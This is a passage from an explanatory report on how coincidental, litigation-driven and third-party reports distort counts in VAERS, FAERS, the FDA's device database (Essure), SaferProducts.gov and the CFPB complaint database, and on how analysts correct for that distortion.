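A rule like that guarantees many reports of coincidental deaths. Before the pandemic, about 870 of every 100,000 Americans died each year. At that rate, if 100 million people each received one dose of a harmless vaccine, nearly 17,000 would die within a week. The real figure would depend on the ages and health of the people vaccinated, but 4,496 death reports in six months are not surprising on their own.

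CDC also encouraged people to report. Its smartphone program, v-safe, sent health questions to vaccinated people, and staff called those who had needed medical care to help them file a VAERS report. News coverage probably prompted other reports. Goodman and Nordin's search for words such as "attorney" would miss reports prompted in these ways. These reports also spanned more categories than the thimerosal reports, which had been confined to a few narrow ones.

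### Death reports as death counts

OpenVAERS, a private website that appeared in 2021, copied the public files and displayed running totals of deaths, hospital stays and other outcomes. The site carried a note that reports do not prove cause, but people shared its death totals on social media as the number of people the vaccines had killed. Some totals also included reports from other countries, so dividing them by the number of American doses would not give a correct rate.

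Anyone who searches VAERS through CDC's website must first acknowledge a warning that the number of reports cannot show that a vaccine caused an event, but this warning does not appear in a screenshot of a total.

A VAERS death report can be accurate even when the vaccine had nothing to do with the death. Bioethics Today's *Cut Off at The Evidence Pass* gives the example of a girl who fell into a well 49 days after a vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). VAERS correctly recorded a death after HPV vaccination. A website that includes this report in a total of vaccine deaths is claiming that the vaccine caused the death, when the report shows only that the death came after the vaccination.

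### Myocarditis in young men

The same large volume of reports helped identify a real harm. In early 2021, doctors in Israel and the US military noticed myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in young men within days of a second dose of an mRNA vaccine. VAERS reports soon showed the same pattern.

CDC's investigators then checked 1,991 reports of myocarditis from December 2020 through August 2021 (Oster et al., 2022, *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*). They reviewed medical records, interviewed doctors, and confirmed that 1,626 met CDC's case definition. The typical patient was about 21 and fell ill two days after a dose. Among boys of 16 and 17, there were about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine within a week of vaccination, when one or two would be normal. Publicity could not plausibly explain a gap that large, especially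 since most of the diagnoses were confirmed.

Medical records confirmed the illness, but estimating how much the vaccine had raised the risk required a comparison group. Jake Scott explained in an essay for CIDRAP that the Vaccine Safety Datalink can supply one because its medical records cover both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A diagnosis enters the data whether or not anyone blames a vaccine.

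*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein et al., 2021) used the Datalink to compare people who had just had a dose with similar people whose last dose was at least three weeks earlier. Everyone in the comparison had chosen vaccination, so differences between people who accept vaccines and people who refuse them could not explain the result. Among those aged 12 to 39, myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it) was nearly ten times as common in the first week after a dose, or about 6 extra cases per million doses. Across all ages there was no clear excess, so an analysis of the overall figure alone would have missed the problem. VAERS had helped to show which group to examine.

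CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* describes another design, which compares a person's rate of illness soon after vaccination with the same person's rate later on. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as sex or chronic illness. Linked records also contain errors. A doctor may enter a code for myocarditis to justify a test that then rules it out, so investigators have to check the codes too.

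The FDA added a myocarditis warning to the mRNA vaccines in June 2021. Scott wrote in CIDRAP's *The report that proves the point* (2026) that the rate of myocarditis has since returned to background levels for every formulation now on the market.

### Officials and the raw reports

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in February 2025. Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, left the following month. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that Marks attributed his departure partly to his having tried to prevent Kennedy from getting unfettered access to VAERS. Marks stressed that he had tried to compromise.

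The department hired David Geier, a co-author of the thimerosal papers, in 2025, and Kennedy has said that Geier is working on the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The Datalink is a better source than VAERS for studying autism because it uses medical records, and a lawsuit does not add a diagnosis to those. Using it does not prevent the other faults that the Institute of Medicine found in the Geiers' studies, such as failing to adjust for age.

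Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, wrote in a November 2025 memo to FDA staff that COVID-19 vaccines had caused "no fewer than 10" of the 96 children's deaths that staff had reviewed in VAERS reports from 2021 through 2024. Prasad called this a "profound revelation" that should bring sweeping changes in vaccine oversight, according to Quillette (2025).

Prasad did more than count reports. Doctors can sometimes attribute a single death to a vaccine, for example when someone dies a few days after a dose, the autopsy finds myocarditis, and tests find no virus that could explain it. Since mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, a few such deaths are possible. But outsiders could not judge the ten cases from the memo, which, as Quillette points out, gave no ages, other illnesses, timelines or autopsy results, and no evidence that reviewers had ruled out common viral causes.

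The memo's number also lacked a denominator. More than 20 million American children had received at least one dose, so ten deaths would be fewer than one per two million vaccinated children. Those deaths would still matter greatly, and a proper assessment would compare them with the deaths and serious illness that vaccination prevented. The memo prompted the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) to publish a guide to the federal monitoring systems and how they complement one another.

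Aaron Siri, formerly Kennedy's personal lawyer, cited another VAERS analysis when he argued before CDC's vaccine advisory committee for changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. The 2021 paper, by the vaccine critic Neil Z. Miller, found that reports of sudden infant death in VAERS clustered in the first days after vaccination. Its publisher, Elsevier, later removed it, citing the "expected temporal clustering of events independent of causality", as Techdirt reported. In June 2026, Kennedy wrote to the journal's editor to demand an explanation.

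A hypothetical example illustrates Elsevier's reason. If equal numbers of infants died on each of the 30 days after a vaccination, purely by coincidence, the reports would still cluster near the start, because parents and doctors are much more likely to report a death on day 2 than one on day 25. Clustering was a fair reason to investigate RotaShield, and hospital records then confirmed the excess, whereas Miller's paper drew its conclusion from the reports.

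### The October 2026 plan

On October 8, 2026, the health department announced a four-part plan. It included the proposed payment to doctors for VAERS reports and a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that treats and studies patients who say they became ill after a vaccine. The plan would also update VAERS so that people could file reports from a phone, and require electronic health records to capture adverse events after vaccination. Kennedy presented the plan as a refusal to "dismiss or gaslight" patients.

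The department argues that the existing systems miss injuries. In 2025 its spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, told KFF Health News that VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink were "designed to fail" and accused CDC of suppressing information about injuries. In February 2026, a work group of the vaccine advisory committee, whose members Kennedy had replaced, wrote that US monitoring under-recognizes vaccine harms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC panel advises tracking COVID-19 vaccine injuries*. The group asked for diagnosis codes for "post-acute COVID-19 vaccination syndrome", meaning symptoms in several parts of the body that last at least 12 weeks.

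This argument has some merit. Even Scott accepts that VAERS misses many events, and wrote that anyone who has filled out the form during a busy clinic day knows why. The Datalink does not depend on reports, but its researchers can only count illnesses that doctors record under a recognizable code. Both systems could therefore miss a new syndrome that has no code. Joel Wallskog, a doctor who says a COVID-19 vaccine injured him and who co-chairs the patient group React19, argued for a separate code in Axios' *Effort to classify COVID vax injuries gains momentum* (2026): "It's hard to treat what you can't define." The code could take effect in the fall of 2027.

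The objection to a code for vaccine injury is that it records a cause as well as an illness. The Alliance for Aging Research warned in *Alliance Urges the CDC's ICD-10 Committee to Deny the Request* (2026) that doctors would use the code as a catch-all for unrelated symptoms. Because no unvaccinated patient could be given the code, researchers could not use it to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, as they could with a code that described only the symptoms.

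In CIDRAP, Scott argued that the whole plan would produce worse evidence, and that the objection about unverified attributions applied to the clinic as well as the payment. Scott compared VAERS to a smoke detector, and said the rotavirus reports were useful because comparative studies followed. A clinic that sees only people who already suspect a vaccine might help those patients by finding a mechanism or another diagnosis, but it could not show how often vaccines cause such illnesses.

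Other critics doubted that the department wanted to find out. Gorski (2026), in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)*, noted that the department had announced no budget, structure or leadership for the clinic. Two weeks later the clinic had a name, the Vaccinology and Immunology Center, but Gorski (2026), in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 13)*, argued that its purpose was still to produce evidence for eliminating vaccines. The clinic has not yet produced results that could test this prediction about motive.

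### What payment does to counts

The payment is less direct than the October announcement suggested. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people 65 and over, had set out the details in July. *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes an extra fee for each 15 minutes a doctor spends diagnosing and treating "vaccine adverse effects". To receive it, the doctor must document that the problem followed a vaccination and make an appropriate assessment to rule out other causes, but does not have to file a VAERS report.

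On November 4, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced that it was finalizing separate billing for time spent diagnosing, treating and counseling patients with suspected vaccine injuries. Doctors will therefore be able to bill for treating an illness as a vaccine injury. Any effect on VAERS will depend on whether they or their record systems also send a report.

The required assessment involves more checking than a VAERS report does, which weakens Scott's claim that nothing is verified. But it takes place in the office of the doctor who collects the fee, and for many common illnesses, no office test can distinguish a vaccine injury from a coincidence.

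An invented example shows how payment could affect the count if it did lead to more reports. Suppose 1,010 patients fall ill in the month after a vaccination, 10 because of the vaccine and 1,000 by coincidence. Doctors recognize some of the vaccine injuries, so they are more likely to report those than the coincidental illnesses. Payment then makes them more likely to report either.

| | Coincidences reported | Injuries reported | Total reports | Share that are injuries |
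|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without payment | 50 of 1,000 | 3 of 10 | 53 | 5.7% |
| With payment | 200 of 1,000 | 6 of 10 | 206 | 2.9% |

The number of reports nearly quadruples while the number of injuries stays at 10, so the total doesn't show the trend in injuries. The department could fairly say that VAERS now holds twice as many true cases. Scott could fairly say that the evidence is worse, because reviewers must read about 34 reports to find each injury instead of 18. Which matters more depends on how many reports the staff can investigate.

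Payment could also distort comparisons between vaccines. Medicare's fee would mostly affect reports about vaccines for older adults, such as those against shingles and influenza, and have little direct effect on reports about infant vaccines. Because the fee depends on time, reporting a long and puzzling illness pays more than reporting a sore arm. If that leads doctors to report more of the puzzling illnesses, those illnesses will make up a larger share of reports on vaccines for older adults, and their PRR will rise.

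The department plans an injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, listing the conditions that qualify for compensation, which may create another financial incentive. In July, AMGA (2026), a trade association for medical groups, said the proposed rule was due in November, with public comments open until January 2027. The table could help people with real injuries who have struggled to get compensation, but it would also give claimants a reason to describe their illnesses in its terms, much as thimerosal claimants' allegations of mercury poisoning had entered VAERS as "overdose".

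## Reports from lawyers in the FDA's drug and device databases

Goodman and Nordin had to search VAERS for words such as "attorney" because no field identified a lawyer's report. The FDA's drug database, which until March 2026 was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), has such a field. Researchers have used FAERS occupation codes to measure how many reports came from lawyers and how a signal changes when those reports are removed.

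### The occupation field

The guide to the public data, FDA's *"ASC_NTS.DOC" File for the Quarterly Data Extract* (2016), lists five occupations for the person reporting: physician, pharmacist, other health professional, lawyer and consumer. The occupation code describes the person who supplied the account, even if someone else sent the form. If a law firm tells a manufacturer about a client's injury, the manufacturer may send the report to the FDA with the lawyer as the reporter. A separate field shows whether the report came through a manufacturer.

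The code can be wrong or missing. It gives the reporter's occupation in the latest version of a case, so a doctor's report may be recoded as a lawyer's when a lawyer sends more information. Clients may also file their own reports at a law firm's suggestion, and these are coded "consumer" or left blank. The number of reports with the lawyer code is therefore a minimum for the number that litigation produced.

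It is unclear how many patients report because of lawyers' advertising. Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, a critical post by a lawyer, summarizes a study of 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of advertised drugs over one year. Reporting was associated with Google searches and FDA safety actions but not with attorney advertising, even allowing for a delay of up to two months. But an advertisement may lead someone to search for a drug and then report an adverse event. If so, a model that adjusts for searches would hide part of the advertising's effect.

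Lawyers submit a small share of the reports in the whole database. *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events*, a study of reporting around the pandemic, counted 113,744 reports from lawyers among 3.7 million, or 3.1%. But for a few drugs, lawyers submit most of the reports of the injury in dispute.

### Removing lawyers' reports

Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, is the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined reports linking drugs to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue that has lost its blood supply. They used the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which divides *a/b* by *c/d* and is nearly equal to the PRR when an event makes up a small share of the reports.

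For tenofovir and osteonecrosis, the ROR was 157.9 in all reports and 6.33 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers supplied 5,937 of the 7,027 cases (84.5%), and health professionals supplied 148. The other 942 came from consumers or people with no recorded occupation. Qi and colleagues argue that most reports solicited by law firms come from these two groups.

Removing only the reports coded as coming from lawyers changed few conclusions. Of 47 drugs with a signal for osteonecrosis, 46 still had one, including tenofovir. Using only health professionals' reports left 35 drugs with a signal.

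The ratio for tenofovir was much lower in foreign databases, at 10.5 in Japan (based on 18 cases) and 6.24 in Canada (based on only three). Lawyers file almost none of the reports in Japan, and none of Canada's osteonecrosis cases had the lawyer code. HIV infection itself raises the risk of osteonecrosis, so the researchers also compared tenofovir with other drugs among patients with HIV. The ratio fell to 2.75 in Japan but only to 27.5 in the United States, because the American claimants also had HIV and their reports stayed in the comparison. Tenofovir may still have a modest effect, but a ratio near 158 is not credible.

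The acne drug isotretinoin had an even larger signal, for inflammatory bowel disease. In *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 5,278 such reports in FAERS from 2004 to 2024. Lawyers had submitted 4,483 of them. About 86% of the reports arrived between 2009 and 2014, around the time of several prominent lawsuits. Since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year.

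In the published counts, bowel disease made up 5,278 of the 142,160 events reported for isotretinoin, giving a PRR of 558. Removing the 4,483 bowel disease events that lawyers reported leaves 795 of 137,677. If the share for other drugs stays the same, the PRR falls to roughly 87, still more than 40 times the usual threshold of 2.

Yet large cohort studies comparing isotretinoin users with other acne patients have found no increase in bowel disease, according to Chen and colleagues. A ratio that stays high after lawyers' reports are removed therefore does not confirm harm. Some of the remaining reports may come from claimants coded as consumers or from doctors who had read about the lawsuits, and others may describe coincidental cases.

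Chen and colleagues also found the signal in the European database, with an ROR of 831 compared with 579 in FAERS. This is weak support because the European reports may not be independent of the litigation. About 63% of the database's isotretinoin reports came from outside the European Economic Area, and if many of those were American, the same lawsuits could have inflated both ratios.

Lawyers' reports can also hide signals, both for the litigated drug and for other drugs. Suppose kidney failure makes up 2% of one drug's reports and 1% of all other drugs' reports, for a PRR of 2. If lawsuits over a different drug raise the share among all other drugs to 1.25%, the first drug's PRR falls to 1.6 and its signal disappears, an effect drug-safety researchers call masking.

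Researchers disagree about how much masking matters. Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, tested whether lawyers' reports of one harm obscured another harm from the same drug, and found no meaningful distortion for the two litigated drugs they studied. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, describes a reply by Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA, who analyzed the whole database. They used an algorithm to identify litigation-associated reports and looked for signals with and without them. Of 209,198 signals, 90% appeared in both analyses, and about 4% appeared only without the litigation reports. The signals that emerged this way were most often for kidney disease and kidney failure.

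The two findings are compatible. Most drugs attract few lawsuits, and Rogers and colleagues examined only two drugs that attracted many. But 4% of 209,198 is more than 8,000 signals, and missing that many would matter even if only a small fraction were real.

Litigants continue to use the data. *FDA AEMS*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that advises the defense side, warns that the FDA's new platform gives plaintiffs' experts raw data that is easy to misinterpret. Users must first acknowledge, as on the CDC's VAERS site, that the reports do not prove cause. The firm suggests citing that acknowledgment against experts who claim that they do.

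### Essure

Essure was a permanent birth control implant. Doctors placed a small metal coil in each fallopian tube, and scar tissue grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. The FDA approved Essure in November 2002, and Bayer later acquired its manufacturer.

The FDA received 73,678 reports on Essure in its device database, MAUDE, through 2024, according to its *Problems Reported with Essure*. Most of those from 2013 to 2015 were voluntary reports from women who had the implant. Bayer submitted most of the reports from 2016 onward. The FDA gives the share that cited litigation from 2017 onward. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

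| Year | Reports | Share citing litigation | Reports not citing litigation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,620 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 750 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,450 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,370 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 870 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 590 |

Bayer took Essure off the market at the end of 2018, citing low sales after the FDA required a boxed warning, The Hospitalist reported. In 2019 the number of reports rose to two and a half times the previous year's total. Reports that cited litigation accounted for the entire increase, while the number of other reports fell by about half. In August 2020 Bayer announced a settlement of about $1.6 billion covering nearly 90% of the lawsuits, according to the litigation-services company NeuralIT, and the number of reports fell sharply in 2021.

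These totals leave out most of what Bayer learned from social media. Between November 2016 and November 2020, the company received large numbers of posts and comments about Essure as part of the litigation. Bayer had to report injuries even when it learned of them from a stranger's comment in a legal file. On April 24, 2020, the FDA partly granted Bayer's request for a variance, an exception to the normal rules. This let Bayer file one form a month for what Citeline's *Essure* described as potentially thousands of events, with the details in a spreadsheet.

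The FDA posted ten of these spreadsheets on a separate page and put only summary information in MAUDE. They listed 57,802 events:

- 57,099 serious injuries
- 588 malfunctions
- 115 deaths

Filing each report individually would have raised the Essure total to more than 131,000. It would also have created a false surge in 2020 and 2021, because most of the dated posts were from 2014 to 2016 and most of the dated events had happened by the end of 2016.

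The FDA warned that the events in the spreadsheets were taken from comment threads and were not necessarily separate cases or new to the agency. The descriptions often had too little detail to identify duplicates or to judge whether Essure, or the operation to remove it, had caused the injury. The FDA also gave the usual caution that event rates cannot be established or compared from reports alone.

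The FDA still learned something from the litigation reports about why women were having the implant removed. Before it had interim results from a follow-up study it had ordered from Bayer, it reviewed more than 17,000 reports from 2017 and 2018, most of them from cases that plaintiffs' attorneys had made available. It found that 85% of the reports described a removal, and 60% of those gave pain as a reason. Other reasons included bleeding (14%), a coil that had moved or come out (12%) and perforation (11%).

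Two-thirds of the removal reports gave no outcome. Of the rest, 43% listed the woman's symptoms as gone and 45% as partly gone. Doctors and researchers could use these figures to decide which symptoms to study, but they are a poor estimate of a woman's chance of recovery, because the women whose outcomes were reported may differ from the others.

### How one injury becomes several records

A woman who has Essure removed because of pain might report it to the FDA in 2014 and describe it in a Facebook group. In 2017 she might sue, and Bayer would report the injury after reading her complaint. In 2020 Bayer might find her Facebook comment among the litigation documents and add it to a spreadsheet for the FDA. The FDA would then have three records of one injury, or four if her doctor also reported it.

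A count of deaths can be wrong for the same reason. According to the FDA, submitters coded 102 Essure reports as deaths, but eight did not describe a death. Another 31 referred to deaths mentioned on social media or in other media. Another 30 concerned the deaths of 28 adults, and most of the rest were about pregnancy losses or the deaths of infants. Reading the 102 reports as 102 women killed by Essure would therefore get both the number of women and the cause wrong.

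FAERS gives each case a number, and follow-up reports become new versions of the same case. Analysts keep only the latest version. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million of 24.8 million rows this way. Like the Geiers' check for repeated VAERS numbers, this method misses separate reports of the same injury, because each may get its own case number.

An analyst has to compare the contents of the reports to find those duplicates. For their analysis of how soon osteonecrosis began, Qi and colleagues treated records for the same drug as one case if they matched on the date treatment started, the date of the event, sex and country. This removed 1,215 of 12,392 records that had usable dates, or about 10%. The method would have missed duplicates with a typing error in one date and merged records of different patients whose details matched.

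Litigation reports often lack dates, which makes them harder to match. Only half of the Essure removal reports from 2017 and 2018 gave both the implant date and the removal date. A name or a court docket number would help link such reports, but the public files do not include patients' names.

### Harms that doctors do not report

Doctors leave many injuries unreported, but a lawyer preparing a claim has an incentive to find other patients with the same complaint and can obtain their medical records and the company's internal documents. Deleting reports because lawyers sent them could remove the best evidence of a real harm.

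*Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* (2026) found that health professionals submitted only about a third of the reports of hair loss after cancer treatment. The paper suggests that doctors concentrate on life-threatening side effects and give less priority to changes in appearance that matter greatly to patients. Consumers and lawyers submitted most of the reports for docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug facing lawsuits over permanent hair loss, and the signal for hair loss was much weaker in reports from health professionals.

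The authors conclude that reporter bias inflated docetaxel's signal, and they are probably right. But if doctors underreport hair loss, the professionals' figure could be too low. The true strength of the association may lie between the two groups' figures, but neither group's reports are enough to determine where.

Removing litigation reports eliminates some signals. About 6% of the signals in Muñoz and Dal Pan's analysis appeared only when they included those reports. The most common were for "injury", stroke and pain. Losing the signals for "injury" and "pain" may matter little because the terms are so vague, but losing a stroke signal could be important. In *Synergistic toxicity and clinical prioritization of docetaxel combined with nintedanib*, removing lawyers' reports on docetaxel also eliminated some signals, but the ranking of the main ones hardly changed. Signals with few other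 reports are most at risk. If doctors have reported a harm twice and lawyers twenty times, deleting the lawyers' reports leaves two cases, below the usual minimum of three.

Metoclopramide, a drug for slow stomach emptying, is a useful test case because its main risk, tardive dyskinesia, is well established. This disorder causes involuntary movements that may be permanent, and the FDA required a boxed warning about it in 2009. Muñoz and Dal Pan classified 65% of the 27,918 metoclopramide reports received through 2018 as litigation-associated. The drug can cause the disorder, so it would be wrong to dismiss these roughly 18,000 reports as invented.

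But doctors had known about the risk of metoclopramide for decades before lawyers reported it, and the FDA officials found that peaks in litigation reports can follow well-publicized regulatory action. Pentosan polysulfate, a bladder drug, has a similar history. Eye specialists described retinal damage in patients taking it in 2018, and its US label gained a warning in 2020. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium* found that lawyers had supplied 49.2% of the drug's FAERS reports. In both cases, the first warning did not depend on lawyers' reports, though later reports may have helped identify more of the people affected.

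Lawyers' share of the reports is also a poor guide to whether the harm is real. Lawyers submitted about 85% of the reports of bowel disease with isotretinoin, but cohort studies found no increase in risk. Litigation accounted for 65% of the reports on metoclopramide, which has a proven risk.

The evidence on Essure is mixed. New York hospital data published in 2015 showed that women with the implant were about ten times as likely to need another operation within a year as women who had surgical sterilization. French data published in 2018 also showed more repeat operations and failed sterilizations, but no increase in allergies, autoimmune disease or several other general health problems. Complaints about the implant itself therefore had independent support, but support was weaker for some of the wider symptoms in MAUDE, which include 7,246 mentions of fatigue and 5,116 of hair loss. The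 litigation reports contain both kinds of complaint, often in the same report, so deleting them all would discard well-supported complaints, and accepting them all would include poorly supported ones.

The FDA also noticed a problem before the flood of litigation reports. By the end of 2016, it had received about 14,900 Essure reports, held an expert meeting, ordered the follow-up study and required the boxed warning. Women had filed most of the reports from the crucial years themselves, so an analysis limited to reports from health professionals would have excluded theirs along with the lawyers'.

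## Consumer complaint databases that screen reports before publication

People who use the FDA's databases have to allow for lawyers' reports after publication, but two other US agencies check reports before publishing them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened SaferProducts.gov in March 2011 to publish reports of injuries and hazards from cribs, toys, appliances and other household products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has published complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus since 2012. Both agencies give the company a chance to respond before the public sees a report. Manufacturers worried that lawyers would fill SaferProducts.gov with claims. At the CFPB, the third parties with money at stake are mostly credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports.

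### SaferProducts.gov

For decades, federal law slowed public access to accident reports about consumer products. Consumers could get incident data through Freedom of Information Act requests or from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's own studies, according to the commission's *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2010). But before the commission could release information that identified a manufacturer, it had to notify the manufacturer and take reasonable steps to make sure the information was accurate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that these requirements also applied to Freedom of Information Act requests. In 2008 Congress ordered the commission to build a public database and exempted the reports in it from these requirements.

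Under the rule for the database, the CPSC publishes a report only if it includes:

- a description of the product
- the name of the manufacturer or private labeler
- a description of the injury or risk
- the date of the incident, at least approximately
- the reporter's category, such as consumer or health care professional
- the reporter's name and mailing address
- a statement that the report is true to the best of the reporter's knowledge
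- consent to publication

The CPSC does not publish reporters' names, and it gives them to the manufacturer only if the reporter agrees.

Lawyers may submit reports because the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) includes attorneys in its definition of "consumers", along with users of a product, relatives, friends, investigators and people who saw the product in use. The 2025 edition and the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* use the same wording. A lawyer's report and a parent's report therefore fall into the same category, whereas FAERS has a separate code for lawyers.

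The CPSC tries to send each complete report to the manufacturer within five business days, and normally publishes it ten business days after that. In the meantime, the manufacturer can write a comment to appear beside the report, or claim that the report is materially inaccurate. A report is materially inaccurate if it contains a false or misleading statement about the product, its maker, the harm or the date, and the error is serious enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decision. The manufacturer must supply the evidence. If the CPSC agrees, it can correct the report, add information or refuse to publish it.

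Congress changed the process in August 2011, five months after the database opened. The CPSC now holds a disputed report for up to five more days. It must then publish the report even if it has not reached a decision, and correct any errors it finds later. It must also ask reporters who leave out a model or serial number to supply one, or a photograph of the product.

Manufacturers had wanted fewer kinds of people to be allowed to file reports. They feared that plaintiffs' lawyers would file reports to create the appearance of a pattern and then cite it in court. They also objected that a lawyer or a friend of the injured person might have no first-hand knowledge of the incident. Two of the five commissioners, Nancy Nord and Anne Northup, voted against the rule in November 2010, partly because of its broad definition of "consumer". In February 2011 the House of Representatives voted to block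 the database's funding, but the cut never became law.

Consumer groups replied that false reports were unlikely when reporters had to give their names and vouch for what they wrote, and when manufacturers could object before publication. They also argued that the old secrecy had done harm because families kept using products after the agency and the manufacturer knew of injuries.

The checks work well for catching a report about the wrong product or company, because a manufacturer can usually prove that mistake quickly. It can rarely prove within ten business days that its product did not cause an injury, and the CPSC does not have to establish the cause before it publishes. A lawyer's truthful report about an injured client would therefore pass every check. If one law firm filed ten such reports, they could look like ten independent warnings, as manufacturers had feared.

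### Company Doe v. Public Citizen

In 2011 the CPSC told a manufacturer that it planned to publish a report linking an infant's death to one of the company's products. The company claimed the report was materially inaccurate, failed to persuade the agency to drop it, and sued in federal court in Maryland to keep it out of the database. The judge sealed the case and allowed the company to use the name "Company Doe". In July 2012 the judge ruled that the report was misleading and barred the CPSC from publishing it.

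Public Citizen, Consumers Union and the Consumer Federation of America, which had objected to the secrecy, appealed. The CPSC dropped its own appeal. In April 2014 the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled that sealing the case had violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records, and that the company should have had to sue under its own name. The unsealed records showed that it was Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers.

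The appeals court did not decide whether the report was accurate, so the order against publishing it stood. A company that loses a dispute with the agency can still win in court, and its objection may well be right. But a lawsuit takes years, and families deciding whether to buy the product during that time would not have known about the report or the dispute.

### The surge in credit-reporting complaints

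Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments and supply them to lenders, landlords and employers. The three largest in the United States, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each have files on more than 200 million people. A person who finds an error can dispute it with the bureau, which must reinvestigate. Anyone can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and expects a response within 15 days, or 60 if the company needs longer.

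The totals below come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The credit-reporting figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a nonprofit that represents low-income consumers, which took them from earlier CFPB reports. The 2019 figure is calculated from the CFPB's published growth rate.

| Year | All complaints | About credit reporting | Share |
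|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | about 155,000 | 44% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.3 million | 79% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.7 million | 85% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 5.8 million | 88% |

Complaints about products other than credit reporting roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, so people were using the CFPB more in general. Credit-reporting complaints grew about 37-fold over the same period. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) put the monthly number at about 70,000 in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025.

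Complaints far outnumber the people who file them. Since 2017, consumers have been able to name up to four companies on one form. Someone with a single credit report error might name all three credit bureaus and the lender that supplied the information, which counts as four complaints.

### Credit repair firms and copied letters

Some firms sell the removal of late payments and unpaid debts from credit reports, because removing an entry can make a loan cheaper whether or not the entry is accurate. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes how credit repair firms use automated systems to challenge any negative item, hoping to overload the bureaus' investigations and get accurate entries deleted. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, accused fraudulent firms of using bots and boilerplate language in CFPB complaints and charging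 their customers a subscription.

The CFPB agrees that third parties are part of the explanation. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) lists credit repair firms and social media influencers who give credit advice, and adds that large language models and AI agents make the problem worse. But it also found that more people were using the complaint process, returning more often, and filing more complaints per session. Credit repair firms could cause all three changes, but so could unresolved errors.

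Some of the wording in complaints appears to be copied. In its annual report for 2025, the CFPB noted that in many complaints about debt collectors, people asked for the original "wet ink" contract. Few people would come up with that phrase on their own, so many of them probably took it from an influencer, a website or a credit repair firm. A complaint with copied wording can still be true, since the CFPB itself offers sample letters for disputing errors, and a person with a real error has good reason to use one. Companies also reuse text, and the CFPB identified nearly identical responses that credit bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times.

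The rejected complaints give a minimum estimate of misuse. In 2025 companies returned 63,200 complaints, about 1% of those the CFPB sent them, because they had determined that an unauthorized third party was involved. They returned another 469,800 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those, and all other companies together for fewer than 47,000. Since people often complain about all three credit bureaus at once, the difference is probably due more to that bureau's criteria than to its complainants.

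The CFPB also found 8% of credit-reporting complaints "not actionable" before sending them to anyone. In its December 2025 report, it attributes most of the gap between complaints received and sent to its efforts to stop third parties who hide their involvement. These complaints and all the credit-reporting complaints that companies returned cannot account for the surge in 2025. Without them, about 4.8 million remain for that year, compared with 2.7 million of all kinds in 2024.

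Many others may have gone undetected. The CFPB and credit bureaus would see few signs of a firm's involvement if it filed under a customer's name and address, with permission to use the account. Goodman and Nordin had similar difficulty identifying claimants whose VAERS reports contained no legal terms.

The National Consumer Law Center argues that the surge reflects real errors. It cites a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study that found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers, or more than 40 million people. If everyone who complained about a credit bureau in 2025 had complained about all three, the 5.1 million complaints would have come from 1.7 million people, about 4% of those 40 million. So all of the complaints could be genuine. However, the error rate was about as high in 2012, when far fewer people complained, so errors alone do not explain why complaints rose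 so quickly.

Complaint rates also vary widely by state. Based on 2020 census populations, Georgians filed about 29 times as many credit-reporting complaints per person as Vermonters in 2025, but only about four times as many about checking and savings accounts. Credit reports in Georgia are unlikely to contain 29 times as many errors. Georgians may have more debts in collection, and credit repair firms may advertise more where people have poor credit. The state totals do not show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

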